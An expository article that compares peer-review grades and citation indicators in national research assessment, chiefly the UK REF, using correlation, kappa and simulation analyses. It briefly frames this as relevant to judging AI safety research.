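# Peer judgment and citation metrics in national research assessment, and what their agreement means for judging AI safety research

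## How countries grade university research

In a national research assessment, a public body grades the research that a country's universities have produced over the past several years. The United Kingdom has run these exercises since 1986, and Italy and Australia started later. Some countries ask panels of academics to read and grade the work. This is called peer review, but unlike a journal's peer review, it takes place after publication. Other countries rely on citation indicators, which are based on how often later publications refer to a piece of work. A few have used both, so the same article can receive a grade from readers and a score from citations, which makes these exercises the largest body of evidence on whether the two agree.

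Money is the most concrete reason for grading. British universities receive part of their public research funding as a block grant, a yearly sum that each can spend on research as it sees fit, and the funding bodies need a defensible rule for dividing it. The current British exercise, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), informs the division of around £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025). Innovate UK's *Research England confirms university funding changes from 2027-28* gives a commitment of at least £2.2 billion a year for England alone. The REF's official objectives also include accountability for public money and some insight into the health of university research. Reputation is not an official objective, but universities advertise good results and worry about bad ones. In *Clear and collaborative REF 2029*, Cross, deputy chair of the group that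 steers the exercise, acknowledges that it influences careers, strategies and investment.

### One article's route through the REF

In the REF, which assesses research at British universities, an output is a single piece of research that a university can submit for assessment, such as a journal article. REF 2029 (2025), last updated in January 2026, requires that an output report research and that it became public between January 2021 and December 2028. The university must also have a "substantive link" to the output. This usually means that an author who contributed significantly was employed there at least one-fifth time for twelve continuous months, in a role that explicitly included research.

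The university chooses which outputs to submit. Each submission holds 2.5 outputs per full-time-equivalent researcher, so a department of 40 sends in 100, mostly what it considers its best. The selection has to represent the range of the department's work, and the university must explain itself if more than five outputs are attributed to one author. The panels never see the rest. Any comparison of REF grades with citations therefore covers only the upper part of what universities publish, where the task is to tell good work from very good work.

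The university submits the article to a unit of assessment, one of the 34 subject groups into which the REF sorts submissions (there were 36 in 2014). This article most obviously fits Public Health, Health Services and Primary Care. If it also belongs to another subject, the university can enter it there too. A different panel then grades it separately, and the rules allow the two grades to differ. Co-authors' universities can also submit the article, and it counts in full each time.

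Each unit has a sub-panel of experts. Four main panels oversee the sub-panels, covering medicine and the life sciences; the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics; the social sciences; and the arts and humanities. The sub-panel judges the article on its originality, significance and rigour. Originality is roughly what the work adds that is new, and rigour is the soundness of its methods and reasoning. Significance is the influence the work has had, and could have, on other scholars or on policy and practice. Citations bear most directly on one part of significance, the influence on other scholars. In REF 2014 and REF 2021, the top rating, 4*, meant "world-leading". Internationally excellent work received 3*, work recognised internationally 2*, and work recognised nationally 1*, while anything weaker was unclassified.

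The public never learns what the epidemiologist's article scored. The REF publishes a profile for the whole submission, which shows the share of work at each star level. Suppose that 40 of the department's 100 outputs receive 4*, 45 receive 3* and 15 receive 2*. The panels draw up similar profiles for impact, which they judge from case studies of effects outside academia, and for the research environment. REF 2029 combines the three with weights of 55, 25 and 20 per cent. If 60 per cent of the department's impact and 50 per cent of its environment reach 4*, the overall share of 4* work is

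0.55 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.20 × 50 = 47 per cent.

Moving the one article from 3* to 4* would raise that figure by 0.55 percentage points before rounding. This small effect is one reason errors on single articles may matter less for a department than for a person.

The funding bodies then use the profiles and staff numbers to allocate money. After REF 2014, the English formula paid nothing for work below 3* and weighted 4* work four times as heavily as 3*. A 4* output brought its university roughly £10,000 a year under this formula, so a close call between two adjacent grades could change a university's income.

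All this reading and selecting is expensive. REF 2014 cost about £246 million, of which universities bore £212 million, and REF 2021 cost an estimated £471 million. Citation data cost very little by comparison, which is why people keep proposing to count citations instead of reading the work. This would save only part of the total, because citation counts could not replace the impact case studies and environment statements. But the saving would still be large, and if the counts produced the same grades as the panels, it would be hard to justify forgoing it.

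### What citation indicators measure

An article's raw citation count is the number of later publications in a given database that cite it. Raw counts are hard to compare fairly because an article from 2021 has had longer to collect citations than one from 2026, and researchers in some fields cite far more than researchers in others. EdexLive's *What is the Stanford–Elsevier World's Top 2% Scientists List?* describes one familiar response to the differences between fields: the list ranks scientists within their subfields as well as overall.

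For articles, the usual correction is field normalisation. The analyst divides the article's citations by the average for all articles of the same field and year:

normalised score = citations of the article ÷ average citations in its field and year.

A score of 1 is the world average. Suppose that mathematics articles from a given year have 4 citations on average and cancer research articles have 40. A mathematics article with 8 citations then scores 2, while a cancer article with 20 scores only 0.5, despite having more citations. The score depends on where the field's boundaries are drawn, which is fairly easy to decide for mathematics but much harder for work between fields.

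Averages of these scores can mislead because a few articles collect a very large share of all citations. If a department has nine articles scoring 0.5 and one scoring 15.5, its average is 2, twice the world level, though nine of its ten articles are cited at half the world level. Times Higher Education uses a mean of this kind in its university ranking and has run into this problem. The Korea Times' *THE weighs halving citation impact share to 7.5% in 2028 rankings* (2026) reports Times Higher Education's proposal to cut the indicator's weight from 15 to 7.5 per cent, so that one or two highly cited papers do less to lift a university's score.

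Percentile indicators limit the effect of a single highly cited article. The analyst ranks all articles from the same field and year by citations and records each one's position, such as the top 10 per cent. If only one of a department's ten articles is in the top 10 per cent, the department's share of such articles is one in ten, the same as an average department's. The same ten articles look outstanding on one indicator and ordinary on another, so any finding that citations agree or disagree with experts applies to the particular indicator used.

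Citation metrics are of little use for judging very recent articles. REF 2029 accepts outputs that appear as late as December 2028, and the panels grade them during 2029. An article from the last months before the deadline will have almost no citations, and neither will the articles it is compared with. Incomplete database coverage also limits the metrics. The computer science panel in REF 2014 received citation data from Scopus, a commercial database, and wanted Google Scholar as a further source. According to REF 2014's *Sub-panel 11*, the organisers and Google Scholar could not agree on a suitable process for bulk access.

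Journal metrics rate the journal rather than the individual article. The best known is the journal impact factor, which is the average number of citations that a journal's articles from the previous two years received in a given year. If a journal published 200 articles over two years and they drew 800 citations in the third, its impact factor is 4. Every article in the journal then gets the same score, even if nobody has cited it. Impact factors are attractive because they are available on the day an article appears, when its own citation count is still zero. A new article's score therefore reflects how often the journal's other articles were cited, along with whatever the editors and referees saw in the new one. The REF barred its panels from using impact factors or journal rankings in both 2014 and 2021, but other countries include them in their assessment formulas.

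### Three national designs

In the early rounds of the VQR, Italy's national research assessment, the agency in charge (ANVUR) graded some articles from bibliometric data (citations and journal metrics) and sent others to reviewers. It then put all the grades on one scale and added them up. This is fair only if a grade means the same thing whichever method produced it, and ANVUR tested this by having a sample of articles scored both ways.

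In Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA), committees relied on citation analysis for most of the sciences and on peer review for the humanities and much of the social sciences. They rated whole fields at each university and did not grade individual articles. Each field's rating therefore rested mainly on one kind of evidence, and the exercise did not produce both a peer review score and a citation score for the same work, so the two can't be compared.

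In Britain, panels decide every grade, and citations are at most an aid. In REF 2021, 11 of the 34 sub-panels consulted citation data. REF 2021 lists thirteen members of those sub-panels, along with representatives of Clarivate, a company that sells citation data, in the group that worked out how to use the data. Under the *Main Panel A supplementary criteria*, sub-panels in medicine and the life sciences use citation information "where appropriate and available" to help judge academic significance. The expert grades in these subjects are therefore not fully independent of citation counts, and some of the agreement between the two could come from panel members having looked at the counts.

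### Where the REF stands now

In September 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, announced a pause in setting the criteria for REF 2029. According to REF 2029's notice, the funding bodies wanted to take stock, align the exercise with government priorities and reflect on feedback from universities. Work restarted on 10 December 2025, the date given for the new guidance in *Supporting your preparations for REF 2029* (2025) by NCCPE, a British centre that helps universities engage the public. With the restart, the weight of outputs rose to 55 per cent, above the earlier plan for 2029 but below the 60 per cent of REF 2021. To keep to the original timetable, REF 2029 also skipped a formal consultation on the guidance and panel criteria.

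Both documents came out in final form on 11 November 2026. All four main panels now share one set of criteria and quality definitions for the first time (REF 2029, 2026). The team describes this as a change of wording that doesn't alter the standard for each star level. Shared wording may help, but it can't ensure that a historian's 4* and a physicist's 4* stand for equally good work, and there is no outside scale to check this against. The January 2026 rules for outputs had left the approach to citation data to the panels and the details to the panel criteria. Universities must submit by noon on 24 November 2028. The results are due in December 2029 and will shape funding from the academic year 2030–31.

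### What agreement would mean

When panel grades and citation scores agree closely in a subject, both may be measuring quality. But the panel may also have looked at the citations, or both measures may follow the journal's prestige and the authors' fame. Either would make them agree even where both are wrong. When the two measures diverge, one may be at fault, each may be noisy, or they may be tracking different things, such as rigour and popularity. A correlation coefficient cannot be used to distinguish these cases, and nobody has a record of each article's true value to check against. People who compare the two methods often treat the expert grade as correct. Whether that is justified depends on how consistently experts grade and what they look at when they do.

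University funding has long raised the question of what anyone may conclude when two imperfect measures of research agree or disagree. The question is also pressing for AI safety research, which aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI systems, because funders have to choose between projects long before anyone can know which of them reduced that risk.

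## Agreement on single papers

Until 2015, anyone comparing British panel grades with citations had to use departmental averages, because nobody published grades for individual papers. In *The Metric Tide*, an independent review of research metrics commissioned by the minister David Willetts, Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues (2015) wanted the comparison made paper by paper. The results are in a statistical supplement, also titled *The Metric Tide* (2015), by the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which then distributed public research money to English universities and had access to the anonymised grades.

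HEFCE started with the 191,080 outputs in REF 2014. It could find citations only for outputs that had a DOI, the permanent code that publishers attach to most journal articles, and a matching record at Elsevier, the publisher that supplied the data. This left 149,670 outputs, or 78 per cent. HEFCE compared their star ratings with 15 indicators, including citation counts, field-normalised scores, two journal metrics, the number of authors, and signs of online attention such as tweets and bookmarks in Mendeley, a reference manager. A paper that two authors had each submitted appeared twice in the data.

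### How closely the orders match

HEFCE measured agreement mainly with Spearman's rank correlation. The analyst puts the papers in order of panel grade, puts them in order of citations, and checks how well the two orders match. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of papers and d is the difference between a paper's two positions. If the order by grade is A, B, C, D, E and the order by citations is B, A, C, E, D, four papers have moved one place. Σd² is then 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0, and reversed orders −1.

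Ranks suit these data because a 4* paper is not necessarily twice as good as a 2* paper, and because citation counts are highly skewed (the median output had 4 citations and the most cited had 2,656). But the REF has only five grades, so thousands of papers tie, which lowers the maximum possible ρ. For papers from 2008, ρ would be only about 0.92 even if citation counts sorted every paper into its grade without error.

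The actual values were much lower. In the table, a positive number always means that papers with better indicator values tended to get better grades.

| Indicator | All years | 2008 papers | 2013 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCImago Journal Rank (SJR) | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Source-normalised impact (SNIP), a journal metric | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Citation percentile | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Field-weighted citations | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
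| Google Scholar citations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Citation count | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Mendeley bookmarks | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tweets | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Over all years, the best indicator was SJR, a journal metric. The REF barred its panels from consulting such metrics, but panel members could still recognise a journal's name.

The correlation of 0.25 for raw citation counts is low partly because it pools papers of different ages. Among 2008 papers alone the correlation is 0.38, and it falls with each later year of publication, to 0.36, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15.

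One likely reason for the fall is that new papers have not had time to be cited. The correlation for Google Scholar counts, which HEFCE did not restrict to the REF's dates and so could include later citations, fell only to 0.25. But something else probably contributed, because the correlation for SJR also halved, and a journal's rank does not depend on how long one of its papers has been out. Panels may have graded new work less consistently because they had seen less of the field's reaction to it, or universities may have chosen their newest papers differently. The correlations alone can't distinguish these explanations. HEFCE used the 2008 papers for most of its detailed analysis, and warned that this gives the highest correlations in the data rather than typical ones.

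Among the 2008 papers, median citations were 4 at 1*, 8 at 2*, 17 at 3* and 40 at 4*. Unclassified outputs, which rank below 1*, had a median of 15. HEFCE suggests that some papers attract citations from critics. This is true, but an output could also be unclassified for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as the submitting author having contributed too little. In support of the second explanation, the most cited 4* output and the most cited unclassified output both had exactly 2,264 citations, so they were very likely the same paper, submitted by two people.

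### Differences between fields

The correlation between citation counts and grades varies widely by field, which a single national figure hides. For 2008 papers, it was 0.68 in Clinical Medicine, 0.61 in both Chemistry and Physics, 0.48 in Computer Science and Informatics, 0.29 in Mathematical Sciences, 0.11 in Law and −0.09 in Philosophy. The Philosophy figure rests on 115 outputs and has a margin of error of about 0.18 either way, so it is better read as no detectable relation than as evidence that philosophers on the panel disliked cited work.

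The choice of indicator can matter as much as the field. In Economics and Econometrics, citation counts correlated with grades at only 0.33. SJR, which rates the journal a paper appeared in, correlated at 0.75, the highest correlation HEFCE found for any indicator in any subject.

In REF 2014, 11 of the 36 sub-panels asked for citation counts, mostly in the life and physical sciences, where the correlations are generally highest. Panel members told Wilsdon and colleagues that they used the counts in borderline cases and that the effect on overall scores was limited. The medical and life science panels said they used them only in a paper's favour, typically when its assessors disagreed. If these accounts are right, the counts raised the correlations only a little. But the accounts are recollections, and no one has compared these panels' scores with those of panels that didn't see the counts.

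### Counting hits and misses

It is hard to tell from a correlation how many papers would change grade if citations replaced the panel, so HEFCE used citation counts to predict grades. About 24 per cent of the 2008 papers had received 4*, and a similar share had at least 41 citations. HEFCE therefore predicted 4* for every paper with 41 or more citations and compared these predictions with the panels' grades.

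| | 41 citations or more | Fewer than 41 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel gave 4* | 2,495 | 2,545 | 5,040 |
| Panel gave a lower grade | 2,435 | 13,585 | 16,020 |
| Total | 4,930 | 16,130 | 21,060 |

Precision is the share of predicted 4* papers that did get 4*, which is 2,495 ÷ 4,930 = 50.6 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of actual 4* papers that were predicted to get 4*, which is 2,495 ÷ 5,040 = 49.5 per cent. If this rule had replaced the panels, about half of the 4* papers would have lost their grade, and almost as many other papers would have gained it.

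The rule and the panels agree on (2,495 + 13,585) ÷ 21,060 = 76 per cent of papers, but this figure means very little because most papers are not 4*. Someone who declared, without looking at any papers, that none deserved 4* would agree with the panels on 16,020 of the 21,060, which is also 76 per cent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

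The rule selects 23.4 per cent of papers and the panels select 23.9 per cent. If the two choices were unrelated, both would select the same paper 0.234 × 0.239 = 5.6 per cent of the time, and both would pass over it 0.766 × 0.761 = 58.3 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 63.9 per cent, and

κ = (0.764 − 0.639) ÷ (1 − 0.639) ≈ 0.35.

Citations carry some information about the grade. The rule selected 2,495 of the 4* papers, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included about 1,180. This is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the rule still missed 2,545 of the 4* papers, slightly more than it selected.

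Precision and sensitivity also mislead when the category is common. When HEFCE used a lower bar, predicting "3* or better" for papers with at least 7 citations, precision rose to 81.5 per cent and sensitivity to 78.7 per cent. But 76 per cent of the papers were 3* or better anyway, and kappa fell to about 0.23. In English Language and Literature, the 41-citation rule for predicting 4* had a precision of 100 per cent and a sensitivity of 2.6 per cent, which implies that it selected only one paper.

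The rule also applies the same cut-off to every field, which makes it cruder than it needed to be. In Clinical Medicine, where 41 citations is a low bar, the rule found 93 per cent of the 4* papers, but more than half of the papers it selected had lower grades. In Politics and International Studies, it found under 2 per cent of them. A separate cut-off for each field would probably have agreed better with the panels, so 0.35 is not necessarily the highest agreement that citations can achieve.

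Field-normalised indicators partly deal with this problem. In Clinical Medicine, the citation percentile reached a precision of 75 per cent, meaning that one in four of its 4* predictions was wrong, and a sensitivity of 65 per cent. HEFCE based its summary of the best case on results like this one. It also combined the indicators in regression models, where SJR and Google Scholar citations helped to predict 4* in at least half of the subjects. However, its conclusion about replacing the panels concerns indicators used one at a time, and a good combination could do better.

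### Work that the indicators leave out

Every figure so far describes only the outputs that HEFCE could match to citation data. It matched over 90 per cent of outputs in every subject in medicine, the sciences and engineering, but only 41 per cent in Law, 37 per cent in History, 28 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Classics. When the data are restricted to 2008, the correlation for Classics rests on about 15 outputs, which is too few to count as evidence.

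Books explain much but not all of the gap. Only a quarter of the Classics outputs were journal articles, and a third of those articles had no DOI. Assessors who used citations to judge articles would therefore still have to read many of them, as well as the books.

The missing work may also differ from the rest. HEFCE found that even in subjects with high coverage, outputs without an indicator value differed from those with one in their chances of being rated 4*. An exercise that scored only the outputs the databases cover would therefore grade a skewed sample of each department's work.

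### Lower grades at equal metrics

HEFCE next asked whether papers with the same indicator values received the same grades whoever submitted them. It used a regression to estimate the odds of 4* (the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it) while holding a set of indicators constant. In four subjects the odds were significantly lower for women. Women's odds were 0.8 times men's in Psychology, Psychiatry and Neuroscience, 0.7 times in Computer Science and in Architecture, and 0.6 times in Economics. If a man's economics paper had a 30 per cent chance of 4*, a woman's with the same metrics had a chance of about 20 per cent.

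Early-career researchers in Economics had about half the odds of their established colleagues. In Social Work and Social Policy, the gap appeared for women who were also early in their careers. Most subjects showed no significant difference. But HEFCE's threshold was strict enough that testing 36 subjects would produce less than one false positive on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all four results on women.

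One possible explanation is that the panels, which could see the authors' names, were biased against women. This assumes that papers with equal metrics are of equal quality, so the women's papers deserved equal grades. HEFCE made the same assumption when it used metrics as a stand-in for quality to look for possible bias.

The other reading is that papers with equal metrics may still differ in quality. Citations are a noisy measure of quality, so controlling for them removes only part of any real difference between two groups of papers. For example, established researchers may have had more papers to choose from and so submitted better ones on average. A completely fair panel would then still give their papers higher grades than other papers with the same number of citations.

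HEFCE's data can't show which of these readings is right, because that would require a measure of quality independent of both the panel and the metrics. The first reading is more worrying if citations are also biased, and Wilsdon and colleagues mention concerns about gender bias in citation practices. If scholars cite women's work less than equally good work by men, a woman's paper with as many citations as a man's will tend to be better. If the panel still graded it lower, the panel's bias would be larger than the difference in grades suggests.

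### The case against replacing panels

In the executive summary, Wilsdon and his steering group conclude that individual metrics cannot provide a "like-for-like replacement" for the panels. They want metrics to "support, not supplant" expert judgement. The correlation analysis is only one of several reasons for this position.

The statistical premise is that citations and panels would grade many papers differently, and the table of hits and misses supports this for single papers. The mismatch matters less if some of it is noise in the panels' own scores, which no indicator could reproduce. Critics also object that single papers are the wrong level for the comparison, since funding depends on departmental totals, in which individual errors partly cancel. Wilsdon and colleagues knew of the earlier departmental studies but thought that comparing individual outputs allowed a more robust judgement.

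*Can metrics be used responsibly* (2015), a commentary on the academic blog The Disorder of Things, argues that citations might indicate something about a paper's significance but are unlikely to capture its originality or rigour. The commentary points out that the weak overall correlation is consistent with this. But it is also consistent with noisy panel scores, and the argument fits Clinical Medicine less well, because the panel's scores there correlated fairly closely with citations.

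The risk of gaming would be an argument against grading by citations even if citation counts and panel grades correlated perfectly. Panels decided the grades in 2014, so authors had little reason to inflate their citations for the REF. If funding depended on citation counts, they would have a reason, and the agreement measured beforehand might not last. People who gave evidence to Wilsdon and colleagues feared that researchers would form "citation clubs" to cite one another, and that effort would drift away from whole disciplines. These fears are reasonable, but they are forecasts, and the review doesn't measure how large the distortion would be in Britain. Peer review also encourages strategic behavior, since universities already choose which outputs to submit with the panels in mind.

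Legitimacy is a separate issue. Wilsdon's summary reports that peer review has widespread support across disciplines and that most respondents to the review were sceptical of giving metrics a larger role, though a significant minority were more favourable. Wilsdon and colleagues add that strong correlations would be necessary but not sufficient for replacing peer review, because national assessments do more than distribute funds. None of this is evidence that the panels' grades are correct, and the respondents came largely from the community that the panels assess. But a funding rule that universities regard as arbitrary will be hard to sustain, even if it produces about the same results as peer review. A government that cared mainly about cost could give legitimacy little weight without disputing the figures in the supplement.

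Even the savings from replacing reading with citations may be smaller than they look. Much of what universities spend on the REF goes into deciding what to submit, and Wilsdon and colleagues point out that this work would remain. Supplying citation data to some panels in 2014 had added costs, because universities began checking the data and using it in their own preparations. Wilsdon and colleagues recommended keeping citation data as an aid to the panels and making more use of numbers in assessing the research environment, where they had found enthusiasm for doing so.

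### The question reopened in 2022

Seven years later the funding bodies commissioned a follow-up as part of a wider programme on the future of the REF. In its terms of reference, *Reviewing the role of metrics in research assessment*, the national research funding agency, UKRI, asked whether newer data and methods had overturned any of the 2015 conclusions. In *Harnessing the Metric Tide*, Curry, Gadd and Wilsdon (2022) made ten recommendations, including to avoid all-metric approaches to the REF. Wilsdon had chaired the first review and Curry had sat on its steering group, so the second review is not an independent check on the first.

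According to Times Higher Education's *Avoid all-metric approach to REF, says review*, the follow-up review acknowledged that analytical advances might have created more opportunities to use metrics. It still concluded that a citation-led assessment of outputs was unlikely to give researchers, government and other stakeholders what they needed from the exercise. It also concluded that no available indicator of impact outside academia came close to the richness of the written case studies.

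*Harnessing the Metric Tide* did propose a different kind of indicator, which it called "data for good". Examples included gender and ethnicity pay gaps and the share of research staff on short-term contracts, which would inform the judgement of a university's research environment. Gadd, Wilsdon and Curry, writing on the day of publication, also wanted the communities under evaluation to help design and interpret the indicators. A field that databases cover poorly would presumably object early in such a process.

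While the follow-up was under way, Wilsdon gave a more direct reason for keeping the panels, arguing in Times Higher Education's *Metric Tide II ‘no foregone conclusion’, says REF review lead* that relying on metrics alone "would deliver a different outcome for the sector". When the follow-up appeared, Times Higher Education noted that advocates of metrics expect nearly identical league tables and allocations in many subjects. The two sides disagree about the totals for whole universities and departments, and a correlation of 0.25 or 0.38 for single papers is compatible with either view.

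## Why departments agree more than papers do

HEFCE found that most correlations between citations and panel grades for single papers lay between about 0.2 and 0.4. Studies comparing citations with panel results for whole departments, which date back to 1988, typically report correlations of about 0.7, and sometimes 0.9. Traag and Waltman (2019) reviewed these studies in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* and tried to explain the gap. The high and low figures can both be right, even for the same papers and grades. Averaging over many papers removes noise, which legitimately raises the correlation. However, many of the highest figures mostly reflect large differences in department size.

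### What averaging does

Suppose the panel's scores for papers and the citation scores each have a variance of 1. In both, 0.1 of the variance comes from true differences in quality between departments, 0.2 from true differences between papers in the same department, and 0.7 from error. Suppose also that the panel's errors are independent of the errors in the citation scores, and that both are independent from one paper to the next. The two scores then share only true quality, so their correlation for single papers is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30.

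Now take the average score of n papers from each department. All papers from a department share its general level, so averaging leaves the 0.1 untouched. Everything else varies from paper to paper, and averaging divides its variance by n. The correlation between the two averages is

r = (0.1 + 0.2/n) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/n).

The correlation between the two measures' department averages is 0.12 ÷ 0.19 = 0.63 with 10 papers per department and 0.104 ÷ 0.118 = 0.88 with 50, even though neither measure has become more accurate for individual papers.

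Averaging papers by department raises agreement only if departments really differ. The usual explanation, that the errors cancel out, is true but incomplete, because averaging also cancels the true differences between papers in the same department. If departments did not differ at all, and the whole 0.3 came from differences between papers within them, the formula would become (0.3/n) ÷ (1/n), and the correlation would stay at 0.30 however many papers were averaged.

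It also matters that the errors are independent. Suppose that citations favour some departments over others of equal quality, perhaps because those departments work in heavily cited specialties, and that this bias has a variance of 0.05. All papers from a department share the bias, so averaging can't reduce it. The variance of the citation averages becomes 0.15 + 0.9/n, and the correlation is

r = (0.1 + 0.2/n) ÷ √[(0.1 + 0.9/n) × (0.15 + 0.9/n)].

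| Papers per department | Independent errors only | With a departmental bias in citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The bias lowers the correlation by only 0.01 for single papers, but for departments it means the correlation can't exceed 0.82. A study of single papers therefore can't establish whether a metric treats departments fairly, which is one good reason to study departments directly.

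A bias that the panel and the citation metric share increases their agreement instead. If fame raises a department's score on both measures, again with a variance of 0.05, the correlation for 50 papers rises from 0.88 to 0.92, even though each measure now follows true quality less closely.

### What multiplying by size does

Averages and shares are size-independent, so a department does not score higher merely by being large. Totals, such as the number of 4* papers or the number of citations, are size-dependent. Suppose a department with 20 papers has 40 per cent of them at 4* and 10 per cent among the most cited, while a department with 200 papers has 20 per cent at 4* and 30 per cent among the most cited. By share, the small department ranks higher on peer review and the large one ranks higher on citations, so the two measures disagree. By total, they agree, because the large department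 has 40 papers at 4* against 8 for the small one, and 60 among the most cited against 2.

Traag and Waltman used a simulation to show how strong this effect can be. They drew two unrelated quality scores for each of 1,000 imaginary departments and multiplied both by the department's size. The sizes came from a skewed distribution, with many small departments and a few very large ones. The resulting totals can correlate at 0.7 to 0.8. The theoretical correlation for this set-up is about 0.65, but a single sample can differ substantially from that because a few very large departments dominate it.

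Real data show the same thing. In Mathematical Sciences in REF 2014, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.96 by totals but only 0.39 by shares. *Have you Read This?* (Checchi, Ciolfi and colleagues, 2021) rescored 139,468 articles from REF 2014 with the bibliometric algorithm from Italy's VQR. The gap was wider in Modern Languages, where departments' average scores correlated with the panel's averages at 0.001, while the funding that the two methods would have produced correlated at 0.964.

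For whole universities, Checchi and colleagues report a funding correlation of 0.9997. This calculation keeps the panels' scores for impact and research environment, but the figure is still 0.994 when funding depends on outputs alone. They take this as a sign that a much cheaper exercise could have distributed nearly the same money. That may be true, but a formula that ignored quality and paid universities by headcount would probably also correlate highly with actual funding. The correlation would have to be compared with that baseline before it could count as evidence that the algorithm recognises good research. (Three of the five economists and analysts behind the study also worked for ANVUR, the agency whose algorithm it tested.)

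The effect appears in the earliest studies. For the first British exercise, in 1986, Carpenter and colleagues found that peer ratings correlated at 0.63 in Physics and 0.77 in Chemistry with a citation measure that grew with a department's size. When they used the same measure per paper, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.34. *Comparison of a citation-based indicator and peer review* (Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues, 2013) found correlations of 0.34 to 0.60 using averages and 0.87 to 0.97 using totals for the 2008 exercise, the REF's predecessor. In History, the correlation for the same departments was 0.34 using averages and 0.88 using totals.

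Mryglod and colleagues defend using totals because averages give a history group of 6 people as much weight as one of 20, although the smaller group's average is less reliable. This complaint is fair, but giving large groups more weight when correlating the averages could address it without adding size to both measures. Mryglod and colleagues conclude that citations might help allocate money to large groups in the natural sciences, but that nobody should use them to rank departments.

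The best-known high correlation comes from *Running the REF on a rainy Sunday afternoon* (Harzing, 2017), which argues for replacing the REF with metrics. Harzing used the free database Microsoft Academic to count citations to everything that 118 universities published between 2008 and 2013. The universities' citation totals correlated at 0.97 with their "power ratings", which are REF quality multiplied by staff numbers. A university's ranks on the two measures differed by 6.8 places on average.

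Power ratings and citation counts both grow with a university's size, so a correlation of 0.97 between them is weak evidence that citations identify better research. When Harzing replaced raw citations with an index that adjusts for the number of co-authors, the London School of Economics moved from 18 places below Liverpool to 23 places above it, but the correlation with the power rating was still 0.97.

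### How far departments would move

Traag and Waltman tried to measure agreement independently of department size. They matched 133,469 REF 2014 outputs to Web of Science, a citation database, and sorted them into about 4,000 narrow fields. For each department, they calculated the share of its papers that were among the 10 per cent most cited in their field and year, and compared it with the share of its outputs that received 4*. In Physics the correlation was 0.86.

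They also wanted to know how much a department's result would change. To predict a department's 4* share from its highly cited papers, they used the ratio of 4* outputs to highly cited papers in each subject. Physics had 1,363 outputs at 4* and 2,769 highly cited papers, a ratio of 0.49. A physics department with 40 per cent of its papers among the highly cited would therefore have a predicted 4* share of about 20 per cent. If the panel had given it 23 per cent, the absolute difference would be 3 percentage points and the relative difference 13 per cent. The table gives the median differences, so half of the departments would see larger changes.

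| Subject | Correlation of shares | Median shift in 4* share (points) | Correlation of totals | Median shift in number of 4* papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.86 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 12% |
| Clinical Medicine | 0.86 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 15% |
| Public Health | 0.83 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 16% |
| Chemistry | 0.83 | 4.3 | 0.94 | 23% |
| Economics | 0.89 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Biological Sciences | 0.69 | 9.0 | 0.98 | 32% |
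| Computer Science | 0.49 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 46% |
| Mathematical Sciences | 0.39 | 5.9 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Sociology | 0.27 | 4.8 | 0.86 | 26% |
| Law | 0.40 | 8.1 | 0.87 | 85% |

The last column is the most closely related to funding. In 2017–18 the English funding council distributed about £685 million based on output grades, roughly four-fifths of it for 4* papers. Switching to citations would typically have changed a physics department's 4* funding by 12 per cent and a biology department's by 32 per cent, even though the totals correlate at 0.98 in both subjects.

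Even the correlation of shares is a poor guide to these shifts. Economics has the highest correlation in the table, yet its departments would typically move about twice as far as those in Physics, and further than those in Sociology, where the correlation is only 0.27. A correlation depends partly on how much the departments' shares vary. If they all have similar shares of 4* papers, small discrepancies are enough to scramble their order.

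The exchange rates range from 0.49 in Physics to 1.67 in Economics. Traag and Waltman derived them from the panels' own grades, so their citation scores reflect how generously each panel graded. An exercise without panels would have to set the rates another way, and universities would argue about them, since the rates determine how much a highly cited physics paper is worth compared with one in economics.

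Averaging also raises the correlation far more in some fields than in others. In Physics the correlation is 0.61 for HEFCE's 2008 papers and 0.86 for departments. The corresponding figures are 0.48 and 0.49 in Computer Science, and 0.29 and 0.39 in Mathematical Sciences. The indicators differ, so the comparison is rough. But the average mathematics submission had 132 outputs, enough for independent errors to have largely cancelled. Either mathematics departments differ little in quality, or one of the measures has a departmental bias of the kind in the model. In Computer Science, missing papers may partly explain the low departmental correlation, because Web of Science covered only 61 per cent of the outputs.

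### Citations against an imaginary second panel

A shift of 12 per cent has to be compared with the difference a second panel would have made by grading the same papers. Nobody had measured that difference, so Traag and Waltman simulated it. They assumed that every paper has a true value, and that the logarithm of this value has a variance of 1 within a department. The panel sees the true value multiplied by a random error and awards 4* if the result exceeds a threshold. They inferred a department's general level from its actual share of 4* papers, drew plausible true values for its papers, applied fresh errors, and counted how many papers would now get 4*. They did this 1,000 times for each of two assumptions about the error.

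The simulation used two assumed error variances, 0.1 and 1. Two panels' impressions of papers from the same department would correlate at 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91 with the first and 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 with the second, so the simulation covers both very consistent panels and quite erratic ones.

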